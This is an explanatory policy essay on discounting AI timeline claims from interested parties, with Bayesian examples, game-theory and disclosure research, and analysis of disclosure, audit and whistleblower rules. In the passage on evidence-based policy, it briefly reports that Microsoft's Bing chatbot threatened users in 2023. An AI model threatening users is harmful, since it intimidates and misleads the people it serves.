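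Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators would go further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to embed staff from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. People who work in a company every day can find out what it chose not to measure or mention, which a visitor given prepared data may never learn.

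Embedded evaluators may also come to depend on the company, as auditors can, especially if it pays them directly, as it pays Accenture. Before relying on them, a committee should ask who selects and pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can report to a regulator without its consent. Unless a law compels disclosure, the company decides all of this and can change its mind. If the evaluators can't publish their evidence, they should at least be free to publish how confident they are and what a reader would need to see to disagree.

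## Calculating the discount

However much evidence the legislator inspects, part of most claims will still rest on the speaker's word. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the amount by which that word should change her mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(speaker makes the claim if it is true) / P(speaker makes the claim if it is false)

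A probability of 10 percent equals odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds.

Someone who gains from a claim will make it more readily when it is false, which brings his likelihood ratio closer to 1. The discount is the size of that change. Measured on a logarithmic scale, it stays the same whatever the listener believed beforehand:

discount = 1 − log(speaker's ratio) / log(ratio of an equally informed speaker with no stake)

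With a discount of zero, she treats the speaker like a disinterested expert. With a discount of 100 percent, his ratio is 1, which means he would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true, so his statement doesn't change her estimate. The claim would be evidence for the opposite only if the ratio were below 1, meaning he would make it more often when it was false. A company might do this if it announced breakthroughs mainly when its research had stalled and it needed money, but she would need evidence of such a habit. A motive to make the claim isn't enough, because the speaker has that motive whether or not the claim is true.

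### One claim from four speakers

Suppose the claim is that AI will reach some capability within two years, and she gives it a 10 percent chance before hearing from anyone. All the inputs in this table are made up to show the method.

| Who makes the claim | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Ratio | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 30.8% |
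| Developer who gains by it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| Firm that loses by it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 35.7% |
| Lobbyist who always makes it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The formula above gives a discount of about 71 percent for the developer's claim. It gives a small premium when the claim comes from the firm that loses by it, though that firm would keep quiet half the time even if the claim were true.

If a second developer makes the same claim independently, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 again and reaches 20 percent. If he copied it from the first, she stays at 14.3 percent. If she thinks he is equally likely to have copied it or reached it independently, she expects him to make the claim 95 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, which brings her to 16.5 percent. Four developers making the claim independently would together move her about as much as the one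 firm that spoke against its interest.

A claim is even weaker evidence when it comes from a news report. If a newspaper would quote any of five such developers who made the claim, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one would make it even if it were false. The article is then almost no evidence that the claim is true, although the same words from a developer she had chosen to ask would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

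A biased speaker's silence can be more informative than his speech. There is a 10 percent chance that this developer would not claim the capability is two years away if that was true, and a 40 percent chance if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If she asks him and he won't make the claim, her estimate of the probability that it is true should fall from 10 percent to 2.7 percent.

### The inputs that matter most

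Changing one input at a time in the developer's case gives these results:

| Input | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| As above | 14.3% |
| He would always make the claim if it was true | 15.6% |
| He would make it 70 percent of the time if true | 11.5% |
| He would make it 80 percent of the time if false | 11.1% |
| He would make it 30 percent of the time if false | 25% |
| He would make it 10 percent of the time if false | 50% |
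| She began at 5 percent | 7.3% |
| She began at 20 percent | 27.3% |

The likelihood ratio for a claim is the chance that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. The first chance has little effect because it can't exceed 1. If he would make the claim 60 percent of the time when it was false, the ratio can't rise above 1.67, however well informed he is. A regulator should therefore focus on the second chance and ask what he would be telling her if the capability were ten years away. His statements from years when it turned out to be more than two years off are a good guide.

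A legislator's starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio she assigns to a developer's claim. A claim with a ratio of 1.5 can't move anyone far, so two legislators who start at 5 and 20 percent will still disagree after hearing it. They would do better to discuss base rates and disinterested forecasts than the developer's character.

For the firm that loses by the claim, the result depends heavily on the 0.1. She should end at 53 percent if the true figure is 0.05, but at only 22 percent if it is 0.2. She should therefore check that a statement apparently against interest really hurts the speaker before relying on it.

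### Correcting a date

A developer who names a date may be right about the event and wrong about the timing, so the date needs its own correction. If he has a record, she can use his past slip ratios, the actual wait divided by the predicted one:

corrected wait = stated wait × median past slip ratio

Suppose an interested party predicts two years, and their five earlier predictions had slip ratios (actual time divided by predicted time) of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The median is 1.5, so the central estimate is three years. Applying the lowest and highest ratios gives a range of 1.6 to 8 years.

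Even that range is narrower than it looks. If his new prediction resembles the old ones, its slip ratio is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the chance that it falls between the lowest and highest of n earlier ratios is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five predictions, the range from his record is a 67 percent range. She would need 19 for a 90 percent range. If he offers his own range, say 18 months to three years, she should replace it with the one from his record unless his earlier ranges proved reliable.

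Only one of the five events in the same record came on time, so the chance that the event in the original claim will arrive within two years is roughly between one in six and one in three. If some of his predictions are still open, the median doesn't change as long as the time already elapsed puts them above it, but the upper end of the range is then unknown.

The correction can also shorten a forecast. If a panel expects AI to reach some benchmark score in four years, and its earlier forecasts of such scores had a median slip ratio of 0.5, the corrected forecast is two years.

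### Cheap talk and vague dates

So far we have treated the speaker's habits as fixed, but a clever speaker will adapt to a listener who discounts his claims. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this with a speaker who knows a quantity and a listener who must act on his cheap talk about it. They proved that he will in effect report only a range containing the quantity, and that, under further assumptions, she learns more when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found mistakes in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist but confirmed the theorem.

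An example shows why the speaker has to be vague. Suppose everyone knows that a capability will arrive within ten years, with every date equally likely, but only the developer knows the actual date. He wants the committee to believe it will arrive one year sooner than it will. If the committee trusted exact dates, he would subtract a year. The committee would learn to add one back, so he would subtract two, and soon the committee couldn't rely on any exact date he gave.

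Two vaguer messages can still be credible, "within seven years" and "more than seven years". The committee takes the middle of each range, so it expects a wait of 3.5 years after the first message and 8.5 years after the second. A developer who knows that the wait is exactly seven years would like the committee to believe six. Six is 2.5 years from both estimates, so he has no preference between the messages. If the true wait is shorter than seven years, he prefers to say "within seven years", and if it is longer, he prefers to say "more than seven years", so he gains nothing by lying.

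As his interests move away from the committee's, he can convey less:

| How much sooner he wants the committee to expect it | Most messages he can credibly send |
|---|---|
| About five weeks (0.1 years) | 7 |
| Six months | 3 |
| One year | 2 |
| Two and a half years or more | 1, which conveys nothing |

This suggests that the legislator should interpret a bare "18 months" from a developer as "fairly soon", because he risks nothing by adding the precision. It also suggests that he would rather send the vaguer message. In the example, "within seven years" covers most of the possible dates, while "more than seven years" leaves only three, so a developer who admits that something is far off tells the legislator more.

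The model assumes that the committee knows how far the developer's wishes differ from its own, but committees seldom know this. It also leaves out reputation, which matters because a speaker who will testify again next year has something to lose if caught misleading the committee.

### Documents and silence

Economists have also studied speakers who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and by Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*). Its best-known conclusion is that a listener should treat silence as bad news. The approach fits test results, contracts and internal forecasts better than it fits speeches.

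Suppose every developer has tested its safeguards against misuse and received a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common. Each wants the committee to believe its score is high. If the committee assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. Those still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing.

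In practice, some companies have an innocent reason for silence. If one in ten never ran the test and can't prove it, the process stops early, and any company that scored below about 24 can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. If four in ten never ran it, the cutoff rises to about 39. Even a rare excuse can therefore protect many bad results. A committee can remove this excuse by asking each company whether it ran the test, with penalties for a false answer. A claim of commercial secrecy, like the one Anthropic made for its redactions to METR's assessment, is harder to remove, so the committee should draw a weaker conclusion from that kind of silence.

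"Bad news" means news that is bad for the speaker's purpose. If a company withholds its research speed, the figure may be low enough to disappoint investors or high enough to exceed the company's own safety threshold. The legislator has to decide which matters more to the company before she can infer anything from the omission.

### Hearing opposed parties

According to Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, whether the truth comes out when all the interested parties testify depends on the listener. If she understands the subject and knows what each party wants, she may need only one of them, because she can draw conclusions from what he leaves out. If she doesn't, competition between the parties is generally not enough. But sufficiently opposed interests can make up for her lack of expertise, since each side wants to show her any fact that the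 other would hide.

Parties who oppose each other on one question may not do so on another. Safety campaigners and chip makers both gain from an early AI timeline, so neither has a reason to produce evidence for a late one. A regulator assessing timelines needs to hear from someone who gains from a late one and has the means to find evidence for it, such as an investor betting against AI companies.

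Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that the parties provide information she can verify. Two opposing claims that she can't verify add very little. If a trade association that wants delay denies the developer's claim, and its bias is as strong as his, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5. The two ratios multiply to 1, so her estimate returns to 10 percent.

Having more witnesses can even leave a committee worse off. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a listener pays to consult experts one after another. Some are unbiased and others want to push her as far as possible in one direction, but she can't tell which are which. A biased expert does best by imitating an unbiased one, so that the listener stops consulting others. She may therefore end up worse off when there are more experts, when experts are more trustworthy on average, or when consulting them becomes cheaper. A committee can weaken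 this incentive by fixing its list of witnesses before the first one speaks, so that even moderate-sounding testimony can't end the hearing early.

### How people discount in practice

In these models, listeners correctly allow for a speaker's interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people do so when they learn about a conflict of interest. The researchers divided 147 students into estimators, who guessed the value of six jars of coins, and advisors, who could examine the jars closely and suggest a value. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

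The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation of the same name, gives the results:

| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Advisor paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

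Disclosure led the advisors to raise their suggestions by another $4. The gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by less than $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance, so the estimators didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew, and they probably earned less.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth. An estimator who sensibly discounted it could therefore end up further away. The average guess after disclosure was, by luck, almost exactly right, although individual guesses were worse.

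A second experiment avoided this problem by having 135 estimators guess the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses from detailed information. Each estimator had the same advisor throughout, and some of the advisors who were paid for high guesses had to disclose this in their own handwriting. Advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,138, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,394. This time estimators clearly discounted the advice more after disclosure, by $25,609 instead of $11,216. They removed roughly half of the exaggeration instead of a third, but the exaggeration was so much larger that they still earned over a third less than estimators whose advisors hadn't disclosed the conflict.

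*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used later experiments to examine two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosure. They may feel that a warning has freed them from the duty to be fair, or they may expect a discount and try to offset it. For example, a developer who knew that a committee lengthened every forecast by half might shorten its forecasts to compensate.

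Warnings may also fail because people can't ignore a number once they have heard it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the American population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference. The legislator should therefore write down her own probability before she reads a witness's date, because she won't be able to recover it afterwards.

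Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying on purpose. The objection is fair, but Cain has built much of his career on the opposite finding. Deck and Tracy provide more independent support in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

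A committee still has reason to ask witnesses about their interests. Cain expects disclosure to help people who deal with such advice regularly and know how much to discount it, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. A legislator who hears AI forecasts a few times a year, and seldom learns which were right, is probably more like a house buyer. She needs to work out a discount in advance, because a warning at the start of the testimony will not give her one.

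### Large and small investors

Stock analysts offer a test case in which real money is at stake. They tend to rate shares too favourably, because buy ratings bring in more trade and keep companies friendly. Affiliated analysts, whose banks help to sell the shares or bonds of the companies they rate, face greater pressure. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, an early version of a study by Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), reports that only 4.6 percent of ratings between late 1993 and 2002 were "sell" or "strong sell". Affiliated analysts' ratings were about a quarter of a point higher than other analysts' on a five-point scale.

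*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), the published version, compares how investors traded after these ratings, using trade size as a clue to who was trading. In the early version, trades under $20,000 counted as small and mostly came from individuals, while trades over $50,000 counted as large and mostly came from institutions.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
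|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Did not react | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did not react |

Large traders discounted analysts' ratings even more when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally, and in the 2004 version anyone who did so underperformed the market, especially when following affiliated analysts. Small traders may not have known who was affiliated, because finding out takes effort. But they could have noticed that analysts hardly ever said "sell", and they paid no special attention to firms that never handled share issues, although these are easy to identify.

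The large traders still used the ratings but shifted the whole scale down by about one step. A legislator can do the same with a regular witness. If the witness has said "two or three years" every year since 2023, the legislator learns nothing new from hearing it again. A change to "six months" or "perhaps ten years" is informative, because a constant bias affects the old and new estimates alike.

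In later work, Malmendier and Shanthikumar separate strategic distortion from genuine overoptimism. The legislator doesn't need to distinguish them, because both affect the likelihood ratio in the same way.

### Counting one bias twice

Several of the methods above measure the same bias in different ways. For a developer's forecast of two years, the Treasury's uplift for leading-edge projects lengthens the wait by a factor of 1.54. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers suggests a factor of about 1.67, and the slip ratios in the earlier example suggest 1.5. Each factor alone gives a wait of 3.0 to 3.3 years. Multiplying by all three gives 7.7 years, but this corrects for the developer's optimism three times. An analyst should use the most relevant factor, normally the one from the developer's own record if that record is long enough, and treat the others as a check.

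She can make the same mistake when she moves from dates to probabilities. The slip ratios already include whatever effect his interests had on his earlier predictions, so she discounts for those interests twice if she takes a probability from that record and then lowers it because he runs an AI company.

It is as easy to count evidence twice as it is to count bias twice. If she arrived at her 10 percent partly by reading developers' essays, that figure already reflects their views, and multiplying by 1.5 when one of them testifies to the same thing exaggerates the case for an early date. She should base her starting figure on base rates, trends and the views of people who are not about to testify.

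### Discounting only opponents

Suppose one legislator distrusts trade associations and another distrusts developers. Both start at 10 percent and hear the developer make his claim and the association deny it. The first treats the developer as a disinterested expert, with a ratio of 4, and ignores the association, so she ends at 30.8 percent. Her colleague ignores the developer and treats the association as disinterested, so he ends at 2.7 percent. Each can point to a real conflict of interest in the speaker they ignored. If they had discounted both speakers equally, they would still agree on 10 percent.

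A simple test is to work out the ratio for a denial as carefully as for a warning. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Trump would call the danger from AI agents a hoax if there was no danger within a year, and an 80 percent chance if there was. His denial then has a ratio of 0.89 and lowers her estimate from 10 percent to 9. If she drops to 2 percent after hearing him, she must believe that he would rarely deny a real danger, and she should ask why she believes that.

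### False precision

Every number behind the 14.3 percent figure was a guess, so the probability is less exact than it looks. Suppose she could defend any starting probability from 5 to 20 percent, and thinks the developer would make the claim 80 to 100 percent of the time if it was true and 40 to 80 percent if it was false. Her answer could then be as low as 5 percent or as high as 38 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in a way that moves the answer in the same direction, but an answer between 10 and 25 percent would be unsurprising.

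The calculation is still worth doing because it rules out some conclusions. On these inputs, a developer's unsupported claim can't raise a 10 percent estimate to 60 percent or lower it to 1 percent. A briefing should give the range and the guesses behind it, so that a colleague who thinks the developer would make a false claim only 30 percent of the time can use that figure and get 25 percent.

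## Deciding on a rule when the forecast is doubtful

A legislator who has discounted a developer's claim and arrived at a 14 percent chance still doesn't know how to vote, because that chance is high enough to justify a cheap rule but not a very expensive one. She also has to ask what the rule would cost, how much harm it would prevent and how bad the harm would be.

### The break-even probability

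Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A rule against it costs C whether or not the disaster comes, and would remove a share r of the loss. Without the rule, the expected loss is pL. With it, the cost and the remaining expected loss add up to C + p(1 − r)L. The rule is worth adopting if this second figure is smaller, which happens when

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Take a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and two invented rules against it:

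| | Disclosure | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Share of the loss it removes | 5% | 50% |
| Break-even probability | 2% | 40% |
| Expected saving if p is 14% | $7 billion | $70 billion |
| Saving minus cost | $6 billion | −$130 billion |

At 14 percent, she should vote for disclosure and against the moratorium, because the moratorium would prevent ten times as much harm as disclosure but cost 200 times as much.

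Neither vote would change if her estimate were anywhere between 5 and 38 percent, the widest range she thought she could defend. That range includes the 31 percent she would reach if she trusted the developer as much as an expert with no stake. The discount matters only when the break-even probability lies between the estimates in dispute. It would decide the vote on a rule that breaks even at 20 percent, for example. A committee can avoid much of the argument about a witness's motives by calculating the break-even probability first.

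The 14 percent was the chance that AI reaches some capability, but p is the chance of the loss. If she thinks the capability would lead to disaster one time in three, p falls to just under 5 percent. Disclosure still passes, though it would have failed if she had started from the bottom of her range.

The formula also requires estimates of C and r, which are the hardest judgements to make. C, the cost of a moratorium, includes every benefit it delays, such as new medicines. If the moratorium only postpones the disaster, r is smaller than it looks, and if it lets less careful developers take the lead, r could be negative.

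### When the loss is an interested party's figure

The size of the loss usually comes from the same people as the forecast:

| Loss | Break-even for disclosure | Break-even for the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | None |
| $300 billion | 6.7% | None |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 40% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 4% |

Amodei spoke of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage from a swarm. If that means $300 billion, this moratorium would cost $200 billion and save $150 billion, so it would not be worthwhile even if the swarm were certain. If a campaigner puts the loss at $10 trillion, the same moratorium looks worthwhile at a probability of 14 percent. Multiplying the loss by ten raises the expected loss as much as multiplying the probability by ten, so a speaker can make up for a heavy discount by describing a larger disaster.

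She can protect herself by working out how large the loss would have to be to justify each rule. At 14 percent, disclosure pays for itself if the loss would exceed about $143 billion, and the moratorium does if the loss would exceed about $2.9 trillion. She then has to judge only whether the loss lies between those figures, which is easier than choosing a single number.

Opponents of a rule have the same opportunity with C. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the whole estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. If a lobbyist persuades the legislator that disclosure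 would cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the rule's break-even probability rises from 2 to 20 percent, and she votes against it. Supporters can mislead her just as much about r. If hardly anyone reads the disclosures, so that they remove only 0.5 percent of the loss, the break-even probability is again 20 percent.

### Precaution and its critics

Some people think expected losses are the wrong guide when the worst outcome is terrible. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version is compatible with the break-even formula, which can justify a rule at a probability of 2 percent. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, so a developer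 would have to show that a model was safe before building it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both regulating and doing nothing, because each creates risks. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. A moratorium on AI might delay the cures that Amodei expects and deprive network defenders of better tools, so a chip maker could appeal to precaution against the moratorium as easily as a campaigner could in favour of it.

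Sunstein did keep a narrower principle for catastrophes. He thought regulators may reasonably try to avoid the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, provided they still consider the cost. His principle resembles maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, if the disaster comes, the country loses $1 trillion with no rule, $951 billion with disclosure and $700 billion with the moratorium. Maximin therefore selects the moratorium, whether the chance of disaster is 14 percent or one in a million. At one in a million, the country would spend $200 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who lived by maximin could never cross a street.

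The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006 for cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the alternatives could have outcomes they can't accept. The second condition is hard to meet for AI because many people care a great deal about the gains. Whether the first holds is disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have written that estimating the probability of a risk from AGI is "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it.

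Perhaps nobody can defend a precise figure, but the legislator still has to vote. If she rejects the disclosure rule because the forecast is doubtful, she is acting as if the chance were below 2 percent. She can ask a sceptic whether he is confident the chance is that low, even if he won't give an estimate.

Maximin has a further weakness when the witnesses are interested parties. Because it ignores probabilities, whoever describes the worst outcome effectively chooses the policy, and describing a worse one is easy.

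### Tiny chances of vast losses

Calculating expected losses can lead to a similar problem. Suppose a witness warns of human extinction, and the legislator values eight billion lives at $10 million each, somewhat less than the figure American agencies use. The loss is then $80 quadrillion, and the moratorium breaks even at a probability of one in 200,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in 200,000 or one in 20 million, so the formula gives no guidance.

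Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. One reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows, because a liar can promise a large reward as easily as a small one. Another is that remote possibilities exist on both sides. A moratorium might also cause extinction, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic, and at odds of one in 200,000 nobody can show which effect is larger. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, though any threshold is arbitrary.

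Pascal's mugging gives the legislator good reason to distrust an argument that would work equally well if the odds were one in a million, but most people who warn of extinction from AI don't rely on such small odds. The objection doesn't apply to the Anthropic employee who put the chance above 10 percent. That was an ordinary claim about a substantial risk, which she can discount and compare with other estimates.

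### Acting too early or too late

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that governments should prepare for powerful AI to arrive early. If it arrives soon and they are unprepared, the harm could be severe, while if it arrives in 2050 they will only have trained experts and built testing centres too soon. The review also gives the case against this, which is that early rules can favour rich incumbents, hold back open models and defensive uses of AI, and discourage research that nobody will know was abandoned. People underestimate these harms because they are spread out and hard to see. The argument for early preparation can also justify almost any amount of spending, since its supporters can always point to a worse disaster.

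The early history of the internet shows how delay can make security weaknesses expensive to fix. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues describes how researchers were warning about weak network security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Governments prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and by the time the internet was a commercial network they were very expensive to remove. A swarm of AI agents would exploit the same kind of weaknesses.

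Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. The Stern Review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent of global output a year, while inaction could eventually cost 5 percent, and perhaps 20 percent. Those figures made early action look cheap, but the economist William Nordhaus objected that they depended on giving harm in the distant future almost the same weight as harm today.

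### The dispute over evidence

Governments usually respond to a doubtful forecast by asking for more evidence. The first *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* called the problem with this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

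The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps the term. More than 100 experts contributed to it and had full discretion over its content, although 29 countries and three international bodies nominated its advisory panel. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the experts found it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

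The invented moratorium shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose an outside test would give an alarm 90 percent of the time if the disaster was coming and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. An alarm would raise the legislator's estimate from 14 to 59 percent, well above the moratorium's break-even of 40. If she imposes the moratorium only after an alarm, its expected benefit is

0.14 × 0.9 × $500 billion − (0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1) × $200 billion ≈ $21 billion

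Imposing the moratorium immediately has an expected net cost of $130 billion, so she should be willing to pay a great deal for the test. But waiting for evidence makes sense only if the rule will still work when the evidence arrives. If a moratorium could remove only a quarter of the loss by the time of the alarm, its break-even probability would be 80 percent, and the alarm would come too late to justify it.

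The case for waiting for stronger evidence is reasonable, because a rule that commits a country to one course is hard to undo. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that new rules should wait until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics proposed a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. The White House took a similar view in its March 2026 framework, which concentrates on demonstrable harms, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

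Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence can favour whoever controls it. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a machine can work safely many times before it fails. Industries have exploited such gaps in evidence, as tobacco companies did when they called for more research.

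Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by making them document risks and report accidents. Ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one.

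This argument strongly supports disclosure but gives much less support to a moratorium. It also understates the burden of process rules. Casper and colleagues called the danger of making a few extra companies register their models "practically negligible". That is fair for registration, but outside assessments can take months and expose trade secrets. Researchers who study AI risk would also benefit from process rules, which would give them more to study.

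Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 17 academics had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. The omission was a reason to discount the group's judgement, though not to reject its argument. Li and four others from the group later worked on the California report, which recommended much of what Casper and colleagues wanted. So by mid-2025 people on both sides agreed about disclosure and still disagreed mostly about rules that would restrict what companies build.

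When a witness asks for more evidence, a legislator can ask whether he supports making companies produce it. If he does, he probably means what he says. If he opposes that too, she has reason to suspect that he wants delay. She can also ask a campaigner for the rule what evidence would persuade him to drop it.

### Compelled disclosure

Rules that produce evidence are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so the case for them depends less on whose forecast is right. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to begin with these rules. They cited an index of how much the main developers publish, in which the average score was 31 percent for information on how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information on the effects of their models in use. They recommended disclosure of training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects on society.

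They also recommended a system for reporting accidents, limited at first to a short list of harms so that serious reports aren't lost among trivial ones. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. This would make later forecasts easier to check, though companies may under-report, as doctors do with reactions to vaccines.

California acted on part of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic and safety campaigners endorsed the bill, while business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead.

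New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of it after the governor signed it. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the Act's sponsor. OpenAI's public position therefore conflicted with its president's political spending, which is a good reason to look at what an interested party funds as well as what it says.

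Broader state laws have met more resistance. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a wide-ranging AI bill, but he signed it in 2026. In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a 2024 law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

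### Independent audit

Companies choose their own words when they disclose information, so Bommasani and colleagues also wanted outsiders to check what they say. Many developers' terms of use forbid the necessary testing, and researchers who do it anyway risk losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. It would cost the government almost nothing, and the case for it doesn't depend on any forecast.

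Compulsory audits cost more. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would require large developers to have an audit every year, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter. Only companies that earn more than $5 billion a year and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would face continuous assessment by licensed organisations.

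*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Each side also has something to gain. OpenAI's lobbyists backed parts of the bill, and an audit requirement could make the company's products look safer. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification.

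The newsletter's main objection was that a shortage of auditors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and would have the government's own auditors examine the market every year. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself, which would remove the companies' power to choose their auditors but require a well-staffed agency. A committee that can't decide between these designs could begin with the few largest companies and see how long the audits take.

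### Whistleblower protection

Disclosure and audits can miss what a company hides, but its employees may know about it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most existing whistleblower protections cover people who report illegal acts. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, so an employee who reports it could lose their job without any remedy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest covering good-faith reports of risk, and ask whether contractors should qualify as well. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the June draft of the federal law also included protection for AI workers.

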